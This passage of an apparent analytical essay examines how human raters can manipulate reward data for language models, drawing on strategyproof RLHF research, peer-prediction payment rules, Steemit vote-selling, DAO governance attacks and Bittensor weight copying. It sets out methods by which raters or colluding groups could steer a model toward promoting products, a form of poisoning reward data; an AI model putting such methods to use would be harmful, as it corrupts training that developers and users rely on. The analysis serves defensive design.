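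The theorem guarantees only that some voter could gain by lying in some situation, and that voter may need to know how everyone else will vote to find the lie that works. It also needs at least three possible outcomes. With only two, majority voting is strategyproof. Raters who compare two answers at a time can still gain by lying, though, because a reward model uses the comparisons to score every possible answer, so a lie about B and C can help A. Finally, the theorem assumes that voters may have any preferences. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal, choosing the median ideal is strategyproof.

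Chance is a poor way to remove the incentive to lie. Voters have no reason to lie if the organisers draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, or draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) calls such rules unattractive and proves that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery between rules that depend on a single voter and rules that can choose only between two options fixed in advance. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below some other option, the only strategyproof rules left are those that pick a voter by lottery and adopt that voter's first choice.

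### Raters who try to steer the model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to reward data. In its model, each rater receives a fixed list of comparisons and values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy or warmth, using their own weights. Raters care about how the trained model behaves, and the developer wants to maximize their average satisfaction. A strategic rater answers the comparisons as though they had different tastes.

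A rater who picks between two answers can't exaggerate a preference in a single choice, but can over many comparisons. Someone who mildly prefers warm answers, with a reward gap of 1, would pick the warmer one 73% of the time if answering honestly. Picking it every time makes that preference look enormous.

A rater can gain by misreporting even when there are only two raters and two answers. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on warmth, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. Rater 1 cares only about accuracy and rater 2 only about warmth. If both are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, their reported value for A drops to 0, A's total falls to 0.5, and B wins. Rater 1's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

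This lie defeats Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that adds up the raters' estimated rewards and allows for uncertainty in them. A similar lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect minorities by making the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible, so raters gain by appearing less satisfied than they are. Developers who adopt such methods to treat diverse raters fairly therefore still have to worry about whether raters are honest.

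In the worst case, misreporting can destroy almost all of the raters' satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with an example, given here with numbers and features filled in. Ten raters each get 0.1 units of satisfaction from an accurate answer, for a total of 1. An eleventh gets nothing from it, but gets 0.01 from a wrong answer that mentions their favourite brand. The wrong answer is also full of emoji, which nobody likes or dislikes. If the eleventh rater pretends to love emoji as strongly as the method allows, the wrong answer narrowly wins, and total satisfaction falls from 1 to 0.01.

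This attack works only if the majority cares mildly. One rater who cares at full strength can match ten who each care a tenth as much, but would lose badly if all ten cared at full strength too. A developer could block this attack by rescaling every rater's tastes to the same overall strength, but would then lose the information about who really cares more.

Requiring a method to be fully strategyproof can also make it much worse at satisfying raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible satisfaction. With 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. They also show that a strategyproof training method would yield a strategyproof voting rule, so Gibbard's results apply. Suppose each of 40 raters has a favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone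 else, and all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared answer gives a total of 39.6. Picking a rater at random and choosing that rater's favourite, which is strategyproof, gives a total of 1.

### The median as a partial remedy

Avoiding this problem requires an assumption about raters' preferences, and the median rule relies on one. If three raters want warmth levels of 2, 3 and 4, both the median and the average are 3. The rater who wants 4 can raise the average to 4 by reporting 7, but no higher report can raise the median above 3. Reporting a number below 3 would lower the median, moving it further from 4.

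Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea, which they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit a separate reward function for each rater, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each fitted function.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

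The emoji attack fails against this method. Ten of the eleven raters give emoji a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever the eleventh claims.

If the developer knew each rater's reported tastes exactly, honesty would always be a best strategy. Because the developer has to estimate them, a rater may still gain from a small lie. The limit on that gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover every kind of behaviour a lie could lead to, including bad behaviour. Occasional thumbs-up clicks are far too few to fit a reward function for each person.

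The guarantee also requires that the model can increase or decrease each feature without affecting the others. Real features are often linked (a thorough answer can't be very short, for example), and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

There is a cost in performance even when everyone is honest. The method falls short of the best achievable average satisfaction by at most a multiple of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

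ignoring logarithms and how well the comparisons cover good behaviour. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term level, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each of them. The bound keeps its factor of k in the second term even if all raters have identical tastes.

The first term comes from replacing the average with the median. In their proof, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the two as nearly equal in a large group, which is reasonable if tastes are spread symmetrically. If 60% of raters like a feature at +1 and 40% dislike it at −5, the median is +1 but the average is −1.4, and adding more raters doesn't close the gap. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so it also misses a minority's strong and genuine objection. The method is supported by proofs,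 not trials with real raters, so it is unclear how often real preferences are this lopsided.

Strategyproofness only deters raters who act alone. Suppose rater 1 wants the chatbot to promote brand X, rater 2 wants it to promote brand Y, and each mildly dislikes having it promote the other's brand. Rater 3 dislikes both promotions. If everyone votes honestly, both promotions lose by two to one, and neither rater 1 nor rater 2 can gain by lying alone. But if they agree to support each other's brand, both promotions win by two to one, and each comes out ahead if they care more about their own brand than about the other.

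### Paying raters when no true answer is known

Hired annotators are more likely to skimp on effort than to steer the model. A developer could check their work against test questions, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, argue that testing enough items to motivate effort is very wasteful. The developer could instead use peer prediction, which means paying raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers.

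The obvious scheme, paying raters for agreeing with each other, can reward them for not trying. Suppose 80% of items are good and an honest rater judges both good and bad items correctly 70% of the time. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. An honest rater says "good" for 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of items. A rater who says "good" to everything without looking therefore agrees with an honest one 62% of the time, and earns more than a second honest rater would. If both raters always say "good", they agree every time and earn the maximum without looking at any items.

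Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives a rater 1 point for agreeing with a randomly assigned partner on an item, then deducts the chance that the two would agree if each answered at random, saying "good" as often as they do on other items. The developer estimates that chance by comparing the rater's answers on some items with the partner's answers on different ones. Two honest raters' answers match 58% of the time on the same item and 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of the time on different items, so each rater earns an average of 0.58 − 0.53 = 0.05 points per item.

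| Rater | Partner | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Always "good" | Honest | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Always "good" | Always "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows a cue | Follows the same cue | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A rater who always says "good" agrees with a partner just as often across different items as on the same one, so the deduction cancels the reward. Tossing a coin earns nothing for the same reason. In general, if a share g of the items is good and the two raters are right with probabilities p and q, the average pay is

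2g(1 − g)(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

A rater whose extra effort raises their accuracy from 70% to 90% doubles their pay from 0.05 to 0.10. The developer multiplies these numbers by whatever sum makes the effort worthwhile. The multiplier has to be large when nearly all items are alike. If 99% are good, for example, honest raters earn only 0.003 per item before multiplication. Individual payments are also noisy. In the simplest version, which uses one other item from each rater, the pay for an item is 1, 0 or −1, so an average of 0.05 becomes distinguishable from zero only over hundreds of items.

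Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works hard and reports honestly, doing the same is a rater's best choice, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays more. Everyone tossing coins is also stable, because no single rater gains by working when there is nothing to agree with. A few trusted raters are enough to break this pattern, even if the developer doesn't know who they are, because any chance of being matched with one makes effort pay better than guessing. If everyone reverses their true answers, however, they agree as often as honest raters and earn the same, though Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unlikely in practice.

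These results assume that every item is truly good or bad, that raters who try are right more often than not, and that raters can't identify the harder items and skip the work on those. They also assume that raters don't collude, which Dasgupta and Ghosh justify by keeping partners' identities secret.

Hiding partners' identities is not enough if many raters follow the same rule, because they don't need to know who their partner is. Suppose half of all answers run to more than 200 words, length has nothing to do with quality, and a group of raters agrees to call every long answer "good" and every short one "bad". Two members paired together earn 0.50 each, almost ten times the honest rate, without reading the answers, because they always agree on the same item but only half the time across different items. The developer would see excellent agreement between them. When a member is paired with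 an honest rater, both earn nothing. With random partners, members earn more on average than honest raters once the group makes up about 9% of a large pool.

This is a particular danger for AI preference labels, because raters could all adopt the obvious shortcut of picking the longer answer without talking to each other. The rule also assumes that a right answer exists, which is doubtful for preference labels. In the example, a rater whose tastes are the reverse of a partner's earns −0.05 for honest work and would do better by guessing what most people would say. The rule therefore suits questions such as whether an answer contains a factual error. On matters of taste or politics, it would reward minorities for hiding their views, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

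Several researchers have also proposed payments for RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe schemes from 2024 that often extend an idea from auction theory, charging each participant for the loss their report causes others. They consider payments often impractical, so their own method doesn't use them. They also cite a method by Hao and Duan that rewards raters with influence. It learns over time who is most accurate and adjusts the raters' weights in an average. But Hao and Duan assume that raters want to influence the estimated reward, whereas a rater with a product to promote cares about what the chatbot eventually says.

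### Why votes without identities are open to purchase

Colluders on a platform can also pay each other. In *On Collusion* (2019), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, examined this problem in systems like Bihu, a Chinese site where coin holders' votes direct money to authors, as on Steemit. He identified self-voting, plutocracy and bribes as the main weaknesses. Suppose a holder's vote directs $10 to an author. The holder can direct the money to their own second account. If the platform manages to prevent this, the holder can vote for any author who hands back $9, which leaves both better off than if the holder had voted for someone else's better post.

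Without identities, a platform cannot tell these votes from honest ones. A thousand tokens voted by one person look the same as a thousand tokens voted by a thousand readers who each made up their own mind, or by a thousand who took a bribe. The rule has to treat all three cases alike, so anyone who can buy or rent enough tokens gets the same result as an honest crowd. An ideal rule would distinguish the three cases. Buterin wrote in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that $100,000 split between 1,000 people is likely to carry more information than $100,000 in one person's hands.

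A platform also can't count on rival groups to keep each other in check. Suppose three people divide $90 by majority vote. Two of them can take everything and split it 45–45, but the third can then offer one of them $50 to switch sides. The person now left out can make a better offer, and every division is open to an offer like this. Buterin pointed out that many games have no stable outcome once players can form groups, even if they have one when everyone acts alone.

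### Fake accounts or rule by the wealthy

A platform could try to limit the influence of wealthy users by giving large holders less weight per token. Let f(t) be the voting weight of an account with t tokens. Twice the tokens should then bring less than twice the weight, so f(2t) < 2f(t). But someone with 2t tokens can split them between two accounts and get 2f(t). To make splitting pointless, the platform needs f(2t) ≥ 2f(t), which contradicts the first condition.

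If weight is the square root of tokens, for example, a person with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes with one account, 1,000 votes by splitting the tokens evenly among a hundred accounts, and 10,000 votes by splitting them among ten thousand. A platform that knows only how many tokens each account holds must therefore accept either plutocracy or Sybil accounts, where one person runs many accounts to gain votes. To avoid both, it has to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

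Quadratic voting depends on this information. Voters buy votes on an issue, and v votes cost v² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second another 3 and the third another 5. Because each extra vote costs more, people buy several only on issues they care about strongly. This addresses the median's weakness, because a minority can register a strong objection. It also reduces the influence of wealth, since a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes. But someone with a hundred accounts can buy one vote from each, paying 100 credits for 100 votes that would cost 10,000 from a single account. A person without fake accounts can pay a hundred others to cast one vote each. *Quadratic Voting and Collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that if people can sell their votes, the system reverts to one dollar, one vote.

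In a 2025 essay, Buterin uses similar arithmetic to explain why large holders dominate token votes even more than their share suggests. Someone with ten times the tokens has ten times the voting power and also gains or loses ten times as much from the result. Their vote is worth a hundred times as much to them, so they have far more reason to show up, do research and manipulate the outcome. Buterin argues that N identities should cost N² times as much to get as one, because they bring N² times the benefit. A flat fee falls short of this, and Buterin's example is the $8 a month that Twitter, now X, charged for its checkmark, which was too little to seriously limit abuse.

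Strictly enforcing one identity per person would give the strongest protection against Sybil accounts, but Buterin opposes it even when cryptography hides each person's name. People with a single account can't keep a separate pseudonym, governments and employers can force them to reveal what they did under it, and any system will wrongly exclude some people, such as those without a state to issue them a passport. Buterin prefers that services accept several kinds of ID, with no single kind held by nearly everyone. Most people hold a few, and each additional one takes more effort to get. An ordinary person can already get about five Google accounts, which is a tolerable amount of extra influence over a chatbot with millions of users, but five thousand accounts would give one person too much.

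### Verified people can still sell their votes

Checking that every voter is a different person doesn't prevent bribery. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that any voting system that lets users create their own cryptographic keys in an untrusted environment remains open to vote buying and coercion, whatever identity checks it adds. Markets in votes have appeared on token-weighted platforms.

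The traditional defence is the secret ballot. Buterin (2020) recommends it in *Coordination, good and bad* because nobody wants to pay for a vote they can't verify. Voters must be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to. This is hard on a blockchain, which has no trusted party to count hidden votes, but an AI developer already fills that role. Users can record their screens while pressing thumbs-down, but the recording proves little if they can change the rating later.

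*MACI and group bribe attacks* describes a way to bribe voters under MACI, a system that hides individual votes on Ethereum. The briber promises to pay every registered voter if the preferred option wins, and so needs to see only the result. The same offer would work for reward data, since anyone can check the result by asking the finished chatbot which product it recommends. It is a weaker bribe than paying for each vote, because if the option wins, raters get the money whether or not they supported it, and one rating among millions rarely changes the result. It would work best on raters who have no opinion of their own.

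A verified identity may reveal little about who controls an account, as the blockchain Idena shows. From August 2019, Idena required members to prove periodically that they were unique humans. According to Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), the checks did verify humans, but hidden pools of accounts quickly formed, and by May 2022 the network was in crisis. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and, at best, paid people to pass the checks and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. A labelling vendor that checks passports when annotators sign up could miss the same arrangement, because a passport only identifies the person who opened the account, and someone else could be using it a month later. Repeating the check wouldn't necessarily help, since Idena's puppeteers paid people to come back for each one.

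## Records of stake-weighted voting on Steemit, in token-governed organisations and on Bittensor

Steemit's vote sellers traded openly, unlike Idena's puppeteers, who hid their pools of accounts. Many of the sellers' account names contained words such as "boost", "promote" or "upvote". Steemit runs on a public ledger, the Steem blockchain. It recorded customers' payments and the votes that followed, so researchers can look up what happened when a large site weighted votes by tokens.

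### How tokens became votes and votes became money

Steemit users gain voting weight by locking the platform's currency, STEEM, and can withdraw it only in thirteen weekly instalments. This exposes voters for about three months to any effect their votes have on the token's price. Users can also lend voting weight to another account while keeping the tokens, which Steemit calls delegation.

Steemit never formally published its reward formulas, so Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked them out from the source code. Apart from a tiny correction, each vote adds this many points to a post:

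points = stake × voting power × vote strength / 50

An account's stake is the number of tokens it has locked, minus any it has lent, plus any it has borrowed. A user who locks 100 tokens, lends 50 and borrows 30 has a stake of 80. Voting power is a reserve that each vote reduces, and vote strength is a fraction the voter chooses.

A post collects points for seven days and then receives a share of a pool of newly created STEEM in proportion to its points. In August 2018 the pool received about 53,800 STEEM a day, worth roughly $135,000 at the exchange rate Li and Palanisamy use. A post's author took 75% of its payout, and its voters shared the other 25%.

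Voters earned more if they backed a successful post before others did. Each one's share of the voters' money was

(√(b + v) − √b) / √T × min(t/30, 1)

where b is the post's points before the vote, v is the points the vote added, T is the final total, and t is the number of minutes since the author published the post. Suppose a post ends with 100 points. The first voter, who adds 1 point, gets √1/√100, or 10% of the voters' money. The last voter also adds 1 point but gets (√100 − √99)/√100, or 0.5%. If this were the whole formula, everyone would vote at once, so the final factor penalises votes in the first half hour. Someone who votes after one minute keeps a thirtieth of the reward, and the author gets the rest.

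### Votes timed to the second

Li and Palanisamy analysed 539 million operations by 1.12 million Steemit users between March 2016 and August 2018. They found that voting weight peaked at 6 seconds and 1,803 seconds after publication. The blockchain adds a block every three seconds, so the second peak came at the first block after the half-hour penalty ends.

Six seconds is too short to read a blog post, and apart from payment, readers have no reason to vote after exactly thirty minutes and three seconds. Votes timed this precisely look like the work of software set to follow the payment formula. Users with the smallest stakes mostly ignored timing, while larger holders concentrated their votes around the peaks, so the people with the most voting weight were the most likely to time their votes for profit.

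The peak at 6 seconds is odd, since someone who votes then keeps only 1/300 of the reward. Li and Palanisamy suggest that many users were still following the old advice to vote early. Self-voting may also explain some of the peak. The rest of the reward goes to the author, so authors who vote for their own posts lose nothing by voting immediately.

### The market in votes

The 75/25 split made kickbacks of the kind Buterin described attractive. If a vote directs $10 to a post, a voter with an average share of the voters' money collects $2.50 and the author gets $7.50. If the author pays the voter $6 for the vote, the voter ends up with $8.50 and the author still gains $1.50.

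To count such deals, Li and Palanisamy used the short memo that Steemit users can attach to a payment. Customers of vote-selling bots would put a link to their post in the memo, so that the bot knew where to vote. Li and Palanisamy flagged a payment if it passed two tests:

1. The memo contained only a link to a recent post by the person paying.
2. The recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication.

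Of 18.2 million transfers, 5.0 million passed the first test and 2.9 million (16% of the total) passed both. The busiest seller made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million, or just under $9 per trade.

The 16% is a share of payments, not of votes. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so the purchased votes were a small minority by number. They may have made up a much larger share of the voting weight, because the sellers controlled large stakes.

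The count of 2.9 million is probably too low. Li and Palanisamy point out that their method misses customers who pay in Bitcoin or another outside currency. It also misses sellers who take the money with one account and vote with another, and pairs of authors who agree to vote for each other. Overcounting seems less likely, since there are few innocent reasons to send someone money with nothing but a link to one's own post.

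Bots got their large stakes by renting voting weight from large holders, who delegated it to them in return for periodic payments. One holder had earned more than $1.5 million this way and was also the person behind the leading account in Steemit's elections for the people who run the blockchain.

Renting out stake undermines the main argument for stake weighting, which is that people with more tokens will vote more carefully because they have more to lose. Tsoukalas and Falk set out to test that argument. On Steemit, the holder kept the tokens and the risk, while the author who rented the stake chose where the vote went and might own very few tokens. The holder also received all of the rent but bore only part of any damage to the token's price.

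Votes on Steemit directed real money, so people would have had a reason to sell them even if every account had counted equally. The money also attracted automated authors. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes accounts programmed to post automatically and collect rewards, which discouraged human writers. Stake weighting did make votes easier to sell, because a bot with a large rented stake could sell in one vote what would otherwise have taken thousands of accounts.

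### The rule change of August 2019

Steem changed its rules on 27 August 2019. According to the Steemit Team's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* (2019), three changes affected rewards:

- Authors and voters would split each payout 50/50 instead of 75/25.
- Users would get a separate daily allowance of downvotes, so that voting against a post no longer reduced what they could earn by voting for others.
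- A new reward curve would pay more to posts that would have earned over 20 STEEM under the old rules, and less to all the rest.

The new split made selling votes less attractive. In the $10 example, a voter who didn't sell now earned $5 instead of $2.50, while the voter and author could still share at most $10. Users had previously lost income when they cancelled purchased votes, and the free downvotes removed that loss.

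Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, used the date as a natural experiment. They applied regression discontinuity in time, which tests for a sudden jump in behaviour at the moment of the change and assumes that slower trends would have continued smoothly through it. Votes by bots fell significantly, and so did payments from users to bots. The amount of voting weight that users delegated to bots, which was the trade's supply of rented stake, did not change significantly.

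Human users also became less active, casting fewer upvotes, and the total number of posts and comments fell. Users significantly increased their downvoting of people who had downvoted them, which Li and colleagues interpret as partly retaliation. The researchers attribute the drop in posting to the increase in negative feedback.

The new reward curve could explain that drop equally well. It cut pay for small posts on the same day as the other changes, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Several users who replied to the announcement expected the lower pay to drive newcomers away. One wrote that most people's posts came nowhere near 20 STEEM without bots, which would make bots more necessary. If the curve did push people towards bots, the 50/50 split and the downvotes must have more than offset that, because payments to bots fell.

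Retaliation is a smaller danger for reward data than it was on Steemit, where users could see who had downvoted them. Annotators don't normally see who disagreed with them. A developer who lets annotators flag each other's bad work could avoid feuds like Steemit's by keeping the flags anonymous.

### The takeover of 2020

Token holders also elect the operators of the Steem blockchain, called witnesses. The 20 witnesses with the most votes, plus one in a rotating seat, produce the blocks and decide which version of the software is valid. Each account may vote for up to 30 witnesses, and each vote carries the account's full stake. A group with slightly more stake than everyone else combined can therefore fill all 20 top places.

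A few accounts already dominated these elections in September 2018. In Li and Palanisamy's snapshot, 19 of the top 20 witnesses had votes from at least two of the three largest voters. The second-largest voter was the main exchange where Steemit users traded their tokens, and it voted with $12.1 million worth of stake. Exchanges hold tokens for their customers, so some of that stake may well have belonged to people who had no say in how the exchange voted.

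As The Block's *Tron takeover?* recounts, Steemit's chairman announced on 14 February 2020 that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron. Sun put the company's very large stake at 65 million STEEM, according to CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun*. The witnesses feared how Sun would use this stake, and on 24 February they adopted software that disabled its voting power.

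The freeze lasted a week. On 2 March the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex locked more than 42 million STEEM between them and voted with it. Their votes helped Steemit and Tron install 20 witnesses of their own and reverse the freeze. Huobi and Binance denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Sun called the freeze an attack on private property and denied any plan to take over the network. Several Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer.

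Opponents of the takeover copied Steemit's code and its entire history to create a separate blockchain called Hive. Li and Palanisamy had pointed out a year before the takeover that anyone could make such a copy, and that only agreement among the shareholders made one copy the real one. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) lists Hive among its examples of communities that split over a dispute. Annotators who fall out with an AI developer can quit but can't take a copy of the model.

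Both sides of the dispute went against the principle that owners should vote in proportion to what they own. The witnesses cancelled the largest owner's votes, and the exchanges voted with tokens they held for other people. A stake-weighted rule cannot distinguish an owner from a custodian, since it only counts the tokens in the account. The nearest equivalent in reward data is a labelling vendor. A developer may give each of the vendor's 500 annotators an equal weight, but a manager who tells all of them to prefer longer answers effectively has 500 votes.

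### How few holders decide

Many other blockchain projects also let token holders vote, in their case on software changes and spending, an arrangement called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Falk and Tsoukalas followed up their model with data on four of the largest DAOs. For *Blockchain Governance* (2024), Falk, Pathan and colleagues collected every vote that these four held on the Ethereum blockchain up to December 2022.

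| Organisation | Proposals | Average number of voters | Average share of tokens voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 130 | 122 | 3.2% |
| Compound | 141 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Lido | 149 | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Uniswap | 29 | 773 | 4.6% |

In all four, the three or four largest voters together cast a majority of the votes on almost every proposal. Low turnout made the concentration worse, because holders of about 95% of the tokens did not take part in a typical vote. However, large voters do not always agree. When Uniswap voted on whether to expand to another blockchain, the venture capital firm a16z opposed the plan and lost, and some of the delegates to whom it had lent votes supported the plan.

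Fees help explain the low turnout. Voting on the blockchain costs money, and Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, note that the cost per vote is much higher for small holders than for large ones. More holders vote in Uniswap's free preliminary polls than in its binding votes. In 47 of the 48 organisations the researchers examined, everyone can also see each vote as soon as it is cast, so a holder whose side is already winning has little reason to pay to vote.

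Falk and colleagues found that buying enough tokens to change a typical result would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but an attacker can borrow tokens instead. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, studied 28 real incidents, including the Steem takeover. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion for a single transaction and used it to obtain two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a project that ran a digital currency. In that same transaction, the borrower passed a proposal paying out Beanstalk's funds, then repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker made about $76 million.

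Many projects block this kind of attack with a delay between a proposal and the vote. Others let a trusted group veto the result, which Pahari and colleagues describe as safer but contrary to the purpose of decentralised governance. An AI developer can use both defences without giving anything up, because it already has the final say over its reward data and can ignore ratings from new accounts.

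### Bittensor's stake-weighted scores for AI work

Bittensor resembles reward data more closely than Steemit does, because its participants score the output of AI systems. It is a blockchain network with its own token, TAO, and is divided into markets called subnets, each for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it, generally with evaluation software they run themselves. Of the new tokens a subnet receives, 41% go to miners, 41% to validators and the people who lend them stake, and 18% to the subnet's creator. The scores determine pay and don't train a model directly, but miners who want to earn more have to produce what validators score highly, much as training pushes a language model toward high-reward answers.

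Bittensor weights each validator's scores by its stake and lets only the 64 validators with the most stake in a subnet score miners, according to its *validators btcli guide*. To stop a validator from inflating a friend's score, the network lowers any score above the stake-weighted median to that median. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* defines the median as the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake matched or exceeded when scoring the miner.

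Suppose each validator divides 100 points among the miners, and three validators score the same miner as follows.

| Validator | Share of stake | Points given | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| B | 35% | 30 | 30 |
| C | 25% | 90 | 30 |

Only C, with 25% of the stake, supports a score above 30. B and C, who together hold 60%, both support at least 30, so C's score is cut to 30. The miner's stake-weighted score is then 26, instead of the 41 it would have been if C's 90 points had counted in full.

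This protects against exaggeration as the median does in Kleine Buening and colleagues' training method, but only against scores that are too high. If C gives the miner 0 points to hurt a competitor, the ceiling falls to 20, because only A and B score the miner above 0 and A gives it 20. The network then cuts B's honest 30 to 20. The miner gets 15, less than the 18.5 it would get from a plain weighted average, though C loses some pay for scoring too low.

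The protection also disappears if C owns most of the stake. With 55%, C alone sets the ceiling at 90. Bittensor's designers knew this. In *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, Luus, Steeves and colleagues (2023) calculated that honest validators can keep their share of the stake against any dishonest scoring if they hold at least 60% of it and the honest side does at least 75% of the useful work. Those are strong assumptions for a network in which anyone can buy stake.

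### Why matching the consensus invites copying

Validators earn more if their scores are close to the consensus. A validator earns nothing extra for points above the ceiling and loses potential earnings by scoring below it. In the example, a score of exactly 30 pays best, and any of the three validators could give it without knowing anything about the miner. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation behind the network, proves under simplifying assumptions that a validator maximises its pay for a single round by reporting the consensus for every miner.

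The scores were public, so validators could copy them instead of evaluating miners themselves. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide last updated in August 2026, describes how many large validators waited for the others' scores, calculated the stake-weighted median and submitted that. They earned more per token than any honest validator because their scores matched the median, while honest validators' scores differed from it slightly. They also avoided the cost of evaluating miners. New validators may be especially tempted to copy. *Weight Copying*, by Taostats, explains that some miners ignore requests from validators with little stake, and that a new validator needs good returns to attract stake from others.

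Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule would not catch copiers, because copied answers vary from item to item just as honest ones do. If enough validators copy, a few honest ones do all the real scoring, so the apparent agreement of 64 validators may reflect the judgment of only three or four.

Bittensor tries to counter copying by hiding new scores for a time. Validators submit encrypted scores, which the network reveals later, so copiers can see only old ones. Opentensor tested the idea on historical data from 30 subnets, with delays of up to about 23 hours. It added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's return per token below the median validator's, but on the other 10 no tested delay did.

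Copying made financial sense even on the 20 subnets where hiding scores helped. A token holder who doesn't want to evaluate miners can lend tokens to an honest validator, who keeps 18% of the earnings as commission. Copying is therefore the better choice unless it earns less than 82% as much as honest scoring. The copier's earnings didn't fall that low on any of the 30 subnets, and on several they were about 95% of what honest scoring earned.

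Hiding scores temporarily prevents copying only if the scores are out of date by the time they are revealed. When the ranking of miners barely changes, old scores are nearly as good as current ones, and according to Bittensor's guide "nothing can prevent weight copying" in this case. Comparisons of chatbot answers are an extreme example, because the two answers never change. A developer who pays annotators for matching the consensus would have to keep their ratings secret for as long as anyone is still being paid to rate the same pair. A developer who runs the labelling privately can do this easily, but it would be very hard on a public blockchain.

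### Who holds the stake on Bittensor, and who earns

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on all 64 active subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held enough stake to outvote everyone else, which would let them set every miner's ceiling.

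The 90% figure includes miners, who do the work but don't score it and have less need of stake. Among validators alone, the more relevant group for voting power, the richest 1% of wallets in the median subnet held 66%. One person can own many wallets, which would make the true concentration higher. A large validator's wallet can also carry stake from many lenders, which would make ownership less concentrated than it looks, though the validator would still control the lenders' votes.

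Lui and Sun also compared each wallet's rewards with its stake and with its performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | about 0 |

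Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards stake far more than quality. For validators, much of this follows from the design, since the formula multiplies a validator's influence and pay by its stake. The figures for miners are more surprising, because the formula pays miners according to the validators' scores and doesn't include a miner's own stake. Lui and Sun suggest that miners' stake drives their earnings, but earnings could just as well drive stake, if miners who earn a lot leave their earnings staked.

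"Performance" is also a weak measure of quality. For a validator, it means how closely its scores match the median, so a validator that copied the median perfectly would get the highest score. For a miner, it reflects how much validators agree. Neither is based on an independent standard for the work, so a low correlation between performance and reward does not by itself show that Bittensor underpays good work.

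To reduce concentration, Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the level of the 88th-percentile wallet. When applied to past holdings, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But under such a cap, large holders would have split their stake among several wallets to keep their voting weight, as they can under any rule that gives large accounts less weight per token. The 64 places for validators would limit this splitting, though the test did not account for that. An AI developer that knows who its annotators are can impose a similar cap much more easily.

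Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so they may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor, the largest project in their field. Anyone can check their stake figures against the public ledger, but their interpretation calls for more caution. Their data also cover only the old system, ending the day before a major upgrade changed how Bittensor values its subnets. Stake now combines a subnet's own tokens with TAO, which counts at 18% of its amount. Lui and Sun call for a new study of the upgrade's effects.

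### Public ledgers contain no answer key

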